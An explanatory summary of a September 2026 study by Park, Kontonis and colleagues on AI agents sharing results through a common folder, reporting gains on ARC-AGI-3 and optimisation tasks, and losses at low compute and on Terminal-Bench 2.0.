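When attempts take hours and agents work independently, one agent may find a useful trick in the first hour while the others spend the day without it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (September 2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues gave identical agents a shared folder for recording results, failures and code. No agent had a special role or gave orders.

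The first experiments used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. A game counted as solved if any agent completed all its levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of the games, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily.

| Agents | Communicating | Same number, independent | Independent agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
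| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The study summarises this as k communicating agents matching 4k independent ones, though the ratio was 4.3 for three agents and 6.6 for five. Communicating agents each used more tokens, but the larger independent groups still used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many in total as the teams of three and five they matched. The average gain comes from very few games, as teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once. They solved one of these in 65% of attempts, while none of 64 single agents solved it.

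Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. In a two-stage task, one agent might need 2 hours for the first stage and 10 for the second, while another needs 9 and 3. Working alone, either would finish after 12 hours. If they share the result of the first stage, they finish after 2 + 3 = 5 hours. Sharing helps because different agents can do well at different stages, whereas without it a single agent must do well at all of them. If the task has only one stage, the advantage disappears. Sharing resembles search over partial answers, with agents copying promising work from one another, and it needs something like a good process reward model to identify that work.

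Other tasks gave agents a score they could check as often as they liked. In one, they wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. In another, agents had to make the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. A team of four produced one of 1,957 bytes, while the smallest from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes.

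Independent agents did better than communicating ones when compute was low. On ARC-AGI-3, they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because communicating takes effort before it yields anything useful. Five communicating agents sharing one agent's action budget did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.

Communication also did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical terminal tasks. Two communicating agents solved 60.7%, compared with 62.4% for two independent agents and 52.5% for one. The communicating agents had no reliable score for unfinished work, so they could not tell which partial results were worth copying. They also shared one system, where one agent's changes could interfere with the other's. The independent pair also benefited from oracle selection, because the official tests counted a task as solved if either attempt passed.
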